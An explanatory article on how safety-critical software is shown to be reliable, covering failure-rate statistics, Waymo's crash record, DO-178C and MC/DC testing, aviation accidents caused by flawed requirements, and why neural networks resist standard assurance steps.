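Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

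Most growth models also assume that every fix works. A bad fix can make a program much worse, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The 3/*r* rule again determines how long that run must be.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

A 95% confidence level means that a program with a failure rate of *r* or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that a particular program is good enough also depends on how likely that seemed before the test. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test results.

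Littlewood and Strigini first considered an observer who starts in a kind of complete ignorance about a program's reliability. After the program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, this observer gives it a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must believe before testing that the program is almost that reliable.

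The developer's track record could support such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product will miss its target. The ten successes are also doubtful, because nobody could measure whether those products had met the one-in-a-billion target either. Aviation's software standard therefore sets no failure rate for software and grades the development work instead.

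In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still held that nobody could validate the most extreme requirements before a system entered service. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of 10<sup>−7</sup> per demand, and a newer design needed 10<sup>−9</sup>. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who credited them with a universal limit on the reliability that can be shown, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had never proposed one, because what an assessor can show depends on the system and on the money available for tests.

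They changed their minds most about the role of confidence. They argued that reviews and proofs are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. An assessor might therefore estimate the program's "probability of perfection". This estimate is especially useful for software with a long service life, because a perfect program will not fail however long it runs.

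Later researchers developed a cautious version of the Bayesian method, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable starting point consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply it to a safety monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. Before seeing any operating data, their assessor is 90% sure that the monitor errs less than about once in 10<sup>10</sup> decisions, and wants to be 95% sure of some weaker limit.

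Their formula shows how much this prior belief is worth. Call the believed error rate *p* and the limit to be claimed *b*. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in the monitor's favour and needs 19 to 1. In the worst case, a good monitor errs at a rate of exactly *p* and a bad one at just over *b*, so *n* decisions without an error multiply the odds by e<sup>n(b − p)</sup>. The assessor therefore needs

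$$n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{b-p} \approx \frac{0.75}{b-p}$$

When *b* is much larger than *p*, this is about 0.75/*b*, a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 2.9/*b*, almost as much as the rule requires, and one who was 96% sure would need no test. A fourfold reduction is far too small for the test programmes that Butler and Finelli considered, which fell short by factors of thousands. To close a gap of that size, the assessor would have to be nearly certain before the test began.

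The method also shows how much one failure can reduce confidence. A monitor can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who thinks it possible that a good monitor never makes one of these two errors. If this assessor learns that the monitor has made that error, the worst-case confidence falls to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation can restore it. If an assessor with the same beliefs learned only that "a failure" had occurred, the confidence would eventually return to 95%. Because the assessor with less information reaches the more optimistic conclusion, companies should log the type of each failure as well as the number.

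### From 97% accuracy to one in a billion

The same arithmetic applies to a neural network as long as its weights stay fixed. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems. He said machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97%, while safety engineers want errors of 10<sup>−9</sup>.

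The gap looks even wider when both figures are given per input. A detector that is 97% accurate makes errors on 3% of its inputs, or about one error every three seconds if it processes ten images a second. Butler and Finelli's target is about 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup> errors per input, roughly ten trillion times lower than the detector's rate.

Testers can easily measure an error rate of 3%. If a network gets 300 of 10,000 images wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 3.3%. For an extremely low error rate, the zero-failure rule requires the network to classify about 10<sup>15</sup> images without a mistake.

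The comparison is still rough, mainly because errors in successive video frames are not independent. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 3% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the same person in ten consecutive frames would be 0.03<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, and one second of video would be enough to beat Butler and Finelli's target. If the misses all fell on the same people, 3% of pedestrians would never be detected. Real detectors lie somewhere in between, and a person whose clothes or posture confuse the network in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Testers can't tell from per-frame accuracy how often a detector misses someone throughout an encounter, so they need to count whole encounters. Multiplying the failure rates of two separate detectors raises the same problem.

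Many errors are also harmless. A car can miss a person standing well back from the road, or detect someone at 60 metres instead of 80, without hurting anybody. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft refers to catastrophic failures of a whole function, after any backup has also failed. But an average can hide the cases that matter most. Frueh also quotes Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, who said that machine-learning researchers generally focus on average accuracy and safety engineers on the worst case. A detector could score 97% overall and still miss most people in wheelchairs if the test set contained few of them.

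Some researchers hope to demonstrate low failure rates with fewer tests by assuming a shape for the distribution of errors. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and that a tool called RoMA check whether a network meets it. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would give a wrong answer, even if it gave none in the sample.

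The estimates were within 1% of the true values on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact count. That is encouraging, but a fitted curve has the least data behind it in its far tail, where a target of 10<sup>−9</sup> lies. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve and that the result depends on how the tester chooses the samples.

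### Driverless cars

The case for judging a learned system by its record is strongest for cars, because human drivers crash often enough that a fleet's crash rate can be compared with theirs. In the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles. At an average of 25 mph, this is about five per million hours, roughly 5,000 times the aircraft limit.

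Even so, the mileage once seemed impractical. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to road deaths. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

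By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them in commercial service. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
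|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies that it had about 3 when 58 were expected. For a count of 3, the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8. If the figure of 58 is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The estimate has changed little as the miles accumulated. It was 92% in an earlier Waymo analysis of 170 million miles and 94% in the analysis of 220 million miles that Waymo (2026) published in June.

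The result depends heavily on the comparison group. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a comparison with the national average could make Waymo look too safe or too dangerous, depending on where its cars drove. The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Because they describe how people actually drive, they are the right comparison for asking whether the cars reduce harm today, but a careful, sober driver would be a higher standard.

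*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked the results by another method. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving driverless cars, while people often don't report theirs, so the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

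On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers only in Austin, where it had driven too few miles for the difference to mean much.

Injuries fell partly because many of the cars were empty. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent California miles without a passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off fell by 82%, the same as injuries. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited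 scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but they would have expected only about 1.1 at the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes. Showing that Waymo's rate is lower would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and more if one occurred. Waymo has passed that distance but considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

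The record also covers only certain places and conditions. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to new cities or to other companies' cars. Waymo gathered these miles in traffic, so the public was already exposed to whatever risk there was. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by other researchers that limits this exposure by having a company start with a small fleet and add cars only as its clean record supports confidence in the next stage.

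Software updates are a harder problem because the zero-failure rule applies to one unchanged program, while Waymo's 271 million miles combine many releases. Waymo argues that studies of older safety features, such as automatic braking, also pool different versions, and that splitting the data would leave too few miles in each group. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but an assessor who has to approve the next release needs evidence about that release. Waymo relies on separate checks before it puts a release on the road.

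The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so a release that stayed in service for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 3.6 crashes with a serious injury over that distance. If the release had none, that would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it was better than human drivers on that measure. Human drivers would have only about 0.4 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a month without one would be very little evidence that the release was better at avoiding them.

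Salako and Muhammad cite newer Bayesian methods that let assessors carry evidence over from one version to the next if they have reason to believe the change was an improvement. For a small edit to written code, a reviewer may be able to justify that belief by tracing what the edit affects. Retraining can shift any of a network's weights, so the developer needs other evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

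## The steps that standards require for written software

Since testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough for an airliner, aviation regulators mostly judge how its developers specified, built and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Its core differs little from that of its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B, which most research covers. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects, but it may instead show by other means that its software meets the airworthiness rules.

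The standard lists objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that shows the developer has met them. It lets the developer choose the programming language and most methods.

### From hazards to an assurance level

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of an airliner's wings after touchdown. They cut the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels so the brakes can slow it. The aircraft needs more runway if the spoilers fail to open, and it loses lift it needs if they open in flight.

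In hazard analysis, as described in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), analysts look for failures of the whole aircraft's functions, of each system and of each piece of equipment, then classify them by their effects. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that a function that does the wrong thing, or acts when it shouldn't, is often more dangerous than one that stops working. Designers may respond to a hazard by adding a backup or a second sensor, which can create new hazards, so analysts repeat the analysis several times. The analysis catches dangerous designs before anyone writes the code and produces a list of failure conditions, with the severity of each and the reasoning behind it.

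Software gets its assurance level from the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to. The table gives Rushby's count of the objectives at each level of DO-178B. The coverage requirements come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide by engineers from NASA, the FAA and two manufacturers.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
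|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 66 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 65 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 57 | Statements |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | 28 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

DO-178C has slightly more objectives at the top, with 71 for level A.

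### Requirements, design and code

The system requirement for the spoilers might be that they open on the ground and never in the air. But no sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so engineers express it in terms of the signals that the software receives. A simplified version of the rule on the Airbus A320 is that the spoilers may open if both main landing-gear struts carry weight, or if the wheels are spinning. Designers then break this high-level software requirement down into low-level requirements that a programmer can turn directly into code.

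At each stage, reviewers check that the requirements are complete, consistent, precise enough to test, and traceable to the stage above. Some requirements, known in the standard as "derived requirements", don't trace to anything in the stage above. An example is how long a strut's signal must hold steady before the software accepts it. Developers must send derived requirements back to the safety analysts, because a delay that looks like a programming detail could keep the spoilers shut for part of the landing. Each stage produces the requirements, the trace links, and a record of what the reviewers found and how the developers resolved it.

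Reviewers check the design for problems such as tasks that cannot finish in time, and check the code against the low-level requirements. Programmers also follow a written coding standard. Goodloe notes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that these standards usually ban recursion (a routine that calls itself) and allocating memory while the program runs, because both make it hard to work out the maximum resources a program will use. Trace links also help reviewers find code that no requirement explains, in which case either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

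Testers then write tests from the requirements, for both ordinary inputs and abnormal ones, such as a sensor value outside its range. A tester who starts from the code instead tends to treat whatever it produces as correct, and will miss any requirement that nobody implemented. The tests catch code that does not meet its requirements. This step produces the test cases, their results, and links showing which test covers which requirement.

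### MC/DC for "(A and B) or C"

Requirements-based tests may never run code that nobody wrote a requirement for, so developers also measure which parts of the code the tests ran. This measure is called structural coverage, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the strictest form that DO-178C requires.

Suppose the code opens the spoilers when `(A and B) or C` is true. A means that the left strut carries weight, B that the right strut does, and C that the wheels are spinning. A, B and C are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision. Exhaustive testing would take eight tests, one for each combination. MC/DC takes four:

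| Test | A: left strut | B: right strut | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

The tests TTF and FTF differ only in A and have different outcomes, so they show that A alone can change the decision. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. The three pairs require only four tests because TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs.

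In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2<sup>n</sup> for exhaustive testing. Hayhurst and colleagues report 20,256 logical expressions in the software of five airliner units from level A systems. About 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, exhaustive testing of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than a second.

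Weaker measures miss simple mistakes. Statement coverage only requires the tests to run every line, and TTF alone could do that. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which TTF and TFF achieve. But a program that ignored the left strut and the wheels, and opened the spoilers whenever the right strut carried weight, would pass both tests and fail FTF.

MC/DC can also miss mistakes. If a programmer misplaced the brackets and wrote `A and (B or C)`, the program would pass all four tests, and the tests would achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code. The spoilers would then stay shut if the wheels were spinning but the left strut carried no weight. A tester working from the requirement would probably add a case in which only the wheels are spinning, which would expose the mistake.

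Measuring coverage can also reveal an error when every test passes. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A, and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer types B in place of A. Four reasonable tests all give the right output. However, the mistyped expression is false whenever B is false, so the tests with B false cannot check the rest of it, and coverage is incomplete. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should see the error.

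### What uncovered code reveals

DO-178B gives four possible reasons why tests leave code unexercised. If the tests are incomplete, the developers add one. If a requirement is missing, they write it. If the code is "dead" (nothing can reach it), they delete it. If they deliberately switched the code off, for instance because it serves another aircraft model, they show that it cannot run by accident. They are not allowed to write a test from the code just to raise the percentage of code exercised.

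Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, followed this procedure on about 6,000 lines of C that kept a small astronomy satellite pointing the right way. They tested the software from its specification, then measured the coverage. Most of the unexercised code handled errors such as a failed magnetometer or an impossible voltage reading. The specification did not mention some of these checks, so nobody had written tests for them. One function that limited the satellite's magnetic coils never ran because another part of the program already limited them.

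They also found an important fault in how the program checked whether the solar panels had opened. The program originally recorded the panels' state as 0 (stowed) or 1 (deployed). Programmers later gave each of the four panels its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but parts of the code still checked for a 1. After the panels opened, the software would have used the wrong mass distribution for the satellite. The effect was too small to notice in simulations, but the coverage analysis showed a branch that no test could reach.

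### Versions, changes and independent checks

Configuration management gives every requirement, source file, test and result a version number, and keeps a list of open problems. It catches unapproved changes and test results that belong to an older version. It also lets the developer rebuild the exact software the regulator approved. Before developers modify approved software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which sets out what the change could affect and which checks they must repeat. To reuse old software, they must also examine its service history and open problem reports, and check whether its original assurance level is high enough for the new use. The makers of the Therac-25 skipped this kind of work when they reused code from a machine with better hardware protection.

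Some objectives require someone other than the person who did the work to check it, and higher levels have more of these objectives. Quality assurance staff separately audit whether the team followed its own plans. The FAA delegates much of its oversight to engineers it approves who work for the manufacturers. This puts more people on the work, and they may know the software better than an outsider would, but Rushby acknowledges that it can look like a conflict of interest.

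The developer gives the regulator a plan at the start and a summary of what it accomplished at the end. But the FAA certifies only a complete aircraft or engine, not software on its own, because dangerous situations often come from unexpected interactions. In one incident, false signals that a thrust reverser had unlatched caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off.

### How other industries set their levels

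| Standard | Levels, least to most strict | What determines the level |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | E to A | Severity of the worst failure condition |
| IEC 61508 (general industry) | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much the safety function must reduce the risk |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver can control it |
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | Class A to C | Severity of the possible injury, after safeguards outside the software |

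Level A is the strictest grade for aircraft software, whereas class A is the most lenient for medical device software. ISO 26262 is unusual in that a fault the driver can easily correct gets a lower grade than an equally harmful one the driver cannot.

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 (2018) contain tables that rate individual techniques at each level. Both "highly recommend" MC/DC only at their strictest level. Developers may leave out a recommended technique if they can justify a substitute. IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) requires tasks rather than techniques. For example, developers of class C software must write a detailed design for each unit, but the standard doesn't specify a test coverage measure.

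### Why a level is not a failure rate

IEC 61508 assigns a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level (SIL). For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 4 means between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. Developing software to SIL 4 does not establish that it fails that rarely. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate that safety analysts can use like a hardware failure rate.

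Aviation's numerical limits apply to failure conditions of the aircraft. A catastrophic condition should occur less than once in 10<sup>9</sup> flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10<sup>7</sup>, and a major one less than once in 10<sup>5</sup>. Rushby explains the first figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type. If each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, the fleet accumulates about 10<sup>7</sup> hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions. Each must occur less than about once in 10<sup>9</sup> hours for none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet.

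Engineers can check hardware against these limits by combining the failure rates of its parts. They have no such rates for software, and DO-178C's objectives all concern whether the software is correct. More correctness checks do not obviously imply a lower failure rate, and Rushby calls this a conundrum that has received little attention.

The answer Rushby favours uses the "probability of perfection" that Littlewood and Strigini also discuss. Let *p* be the probability that a program contains any fault that could cause a dangerous failure, and *f* the probability that it fails on a given occasion if it does. A program without such a fault never fails dangerously, so

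$$P(\text{failure}) \le p \times f$$

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has a fault, setting *p* to 1, and typically ask for enough testing to show that *f* is below one in a thousand. Aviation regulators in effect assume that faulty software will fail, setting *f* to 1, so the chance of failure depends only on *p*. On this account, the extra work at level A is meant to reduce *p*, and it doesn't measure how often a faulty program would fail.

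Rushby doubts that level A work reduces *p* to one in a billion. Incidents in service suggest that recent software fails dangerously about once every 10 million hours, or more often. Extensive testing of complete aircraft might plausibly bring *f* down to one in a thousand, which would leave *p* at around one in 10,000. The calculation is rough and mixes hourly rates with probabilities per occasion, but it gives some idea of how far actual results could fall short of the nominal target.

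### Do the standards work?

Aircraft software has a very good service record. Rushby knew of no crash in passenger service that investigators had blamed on a software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reported the same for a world fleet of more than 22,000 jets, and called the result comforting and surprising. Software has also prevented accidents. Improved ground-proximity warnings have largely ended crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

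By 2022, after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Daniels and Tudor made the narrower claim that software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C had never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements correctly.

It is much harder to say how much the standard contributed to the safety record. Airliners change slowly, a few experienced companies build most of their systems, and investigators study every accident. Rushby thinks these factors may explain part of the record, and worries that outsourcing weakens them. Manufacturers do not publish their defect data, so outsiders cannot compare the levels or measure what each objective contributes. Daniels proposed taking existing open-source software, verifying it to level D, then C, B and A, and counting the defects found at each stage.

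In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), Daniel Jackson, who had chaired the National Research Council's committee on dependable software, objected to standards that impose the same expensive techniques everywhere. He gave MC/DC as an example, calling it "extremely costly" and saying that studies had not substantiated its benefits. In an industry survey cited by Hayhurst and Veerhusen in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers also called the cost exorbitant.

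There is little public evidence on the benefit of MC/DC, and it is mixed. Daniels cites an analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft that found no significant difference in anomalies between level A and level B code. MC/DC is the only objective that DO-178B adds at level A, so this result is evidence against its benefit, although an automatic analysis of source code cannot show how dangerous the anomalies were.

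The satellite study is more favourable, but it supports measuring coverage much more strongly than it supports choosing MC/DC over a simpler measure. Coverage work took about 40% of the testing time and found important errors that the earlier tests had missed. But Dupuy and Leveson concede that decision coverage could also have exposed the solar-panel fault. The problem that only MC/DC revealed would have done no damage. MC/DC took only a little more work than decision coverage, because only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition.

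Counting the bugs that MC/DC finds may still undervalue it. Tests written from the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. Rushby suggests that MC/DC therefore forces developers to write detailed requirements, and also exposes unreachable code. Daniels's worry about cutting costs also comes from not knowing which steps produce the good record, because a company could drop one that matters.

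### Correct software with unsafe requirements

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. The landing gear struts on the two sides did not both register weight at first, and the wheels aquaplaned instead of turning. The software therefore delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers, as its requirements specified, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

In the simplified spoiler rule, this situation is FTF or TFF, depending on which strut carried the weight. Both are among the four MC/DC tests. The expected result for both is that the spoilers stay shut, so a tester would have recorded a pass. Jackson thinks the flaw might have been noticed if the critical requirement had referred to the aircraft being on the ground. Someone might then have asked whether the wheel signals always matched that condition.

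Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. The aircraft had a new function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high into the airflow. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly. The requirements allowed one faulty sensor to move the tail to its full nose-down position.

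The mistake began in the hazard analysis. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The rules forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, but they allow a function to depend on one sensor if its failure is rated major. Every later step relied on that rating. Reviewers could compare the code with the requirement, and testers could confirm that a high sensor reading moved the tail, without asking how pilots would cope with several alarms at once. To fix MCAS, Boeing changed its requirements, including by making it compare two sensors.

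Other software on the aircraft did miss its requirements. An alert was meant to warn pilots when the two sensors' readings differed, but it did not work on most of the planes because the display software enabled it only on those with an optional indicator. Boeing found the defect in 2017 and judged that it did not affect safety.

In 2020 Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. Following that law, the FAA asked manufacturers in its 2024 guidance on hazard analysis to document more clearly failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

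Rushby found that essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The 787's counter overflow, which came to light later, shows that certified software can still contain an ordinary coding fault. But Rushby's finding suggests that the weak point is translating the aircraft's needs into software requirements. Daniels and Tudor recommend writing requirements in formal languages that a computer can check for gaps and contradictions. They describe a trial on car software in which three methods each found all 48 planted errors, and a tool from Tudor's own company did so 60–80% faster. Such checks are useful, but software that meets complete and consistent requirements can still rely on a single faulty sensor.

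### Tools, and code that an AI has drafted

The tools that developers use to write and check software can contain errors themselves. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, could insert an error into the program, and a coverage analyser could miss one. Developers need to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is trustworthy enough for its role, when it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output by the usual means. They usually don't qualify compilers because they test the compiled program anyway.

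DO-330, a companion standard, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. According to a guide from AdaCore, a company that sells programming tools, each industry sets its own criteria for choosing among them. In aviation, the level depends on the damage the tool could do and the level of the software it helps to produce. A tool that writes level A code needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies the code afterward. A tool that could miss an error but not introduce one usually needs TQL-5.

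The same logic applies to an AI model that drafts code. The draft is ordinary source code, so people can read it, trace it to requirements, test it and measure its test coverage. In a discussion paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without this check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

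In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) tried a similar division of labour on the structural analysis of part of a wing. An AI model wrote a program that generated the part's geometry and passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Some of the later stress results looked good, but the calculations did not meet an accuracy standard Tan had set in advance, so decisions about those results went to an engineer. This was one small demonstration of Tan's own framework, and the program was not flight software, but it does illustrate that a check can be equally strict whether a person or an AI produced the work.

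The independence that EASA's proposal calls for is hard to achieve. A second AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies. Human reviewers are separate from the model, but people tend to trust automated work too much, and Tan notes that training alone does not prevent this.

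Tests have to come from the requirements, and somebody other than the code's author, human or AI, has to confirm the expected results. DO-178C forbids using an AI model to read existing code and generate tests until coverage reaches 100%, because this takes the code's own behaviour as correct.

To skip these checks, a company would have to qualify the AI model itself, by stating precisely what the model must do and showing that it does so. This is very hard for a neural network with billions of weights.

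## Which of those steps fail for a neural network

A team building a pedestrian detector could follow the first few of these steps. It could analyse the hazards as usual, because a car that doesn't brake for a person is equally dangerous whether a programmer or a training run caused the mistake. The analysis would give the detector an assurance level, and the team could write the high-level requirement that the car must detect pedestrians in time to stop. The difficulties begin when engineers try to turn that requirement into something a reviewer can compare with the implementation.

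| Step | Result for a neural network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and assurance level | Works | Both depend on the effects of a failure |
| Configuration management | Works | The record must also include the data and training settings |
| Independent checks | Work | The checkers need their own data |
| Detailed requirements | Need adapting | Examples replace most of them |
| Requirements-based tests | Need adapting | They give an error rate instead of a clean pass |
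| Traceability | Needs adapting | The links stop at the data |
| Code review | Loses its meaning for the weights | There is no readable logic to compare with a requirement |
| Structural coverage, including MC/DC | Loses its meaning | The code's structure barely affects the behaviour |

### The steps that still work

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how a trained component would affect each part of the car industry's safety standard. They found that the standard's failure analysis still applied. A network can have faults that hand-written software can't, such as a poor training set, but these lead to a familiar kind of failure, a wrong output for some input.

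They did want a broader definition of a hazard. ISO 26262 counts only harm from a malfunction, which leaves out harm caused by a driver who stops watching the road because the automatic steering usually works well.

The program that runs the network also suits the standards. A simple network like the toy one does the same multiplications and additions for every image, so engineers can work out its running time and memory use more easily than those of most written programs. A tester who repeats a test should get the same result, because the weights stay fixed in service. But Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found little work on repeatability and none that focused on defining test configurations precisely.

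However, none of this evidence depends on what the network has learned. If the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the detector would be useless, but the code review, timing analysis and coverage figures would all remain valid.

### Examples in place of a specification

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explored how completely written rules could define a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. But this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and anyone whose head is hidden behind something. An object more than 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects aren't pedestrians either. The rule about limbs also relies on words like "leg" and "arm", which are as hard to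 define in pixels as "pedestrian".

Partial rules are still useful. Engineers can specify changes that should make no difference to the network's output. For example, it should still recognize a pedestrian who moves one pixel to the right, or when it starts to snow. A rule like this covers an unlimited number of images, which no collection of examples can do.

Examples have to supply the rest of the specification. The National Academies describe a learned component's data as the specification of its correct behaviour. They consider this specification always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on the assumption that if an input lies between two training examples, the right response lies between their responses.

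Mistakes in such a specification can also be hard to find. People draw a box around each object in a training image and label it, and each missing box or wrong label is an error in the specification. A reviewer is less likely to notice one mislabelled image among many thousands than a mistake in a page of written requirements.

A neural network can learn the wrong rule even from correct examples. The National Academies cite a network for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Nobody had specified that snow was irrelevant, and evidently this wasn't clear from the pictures.

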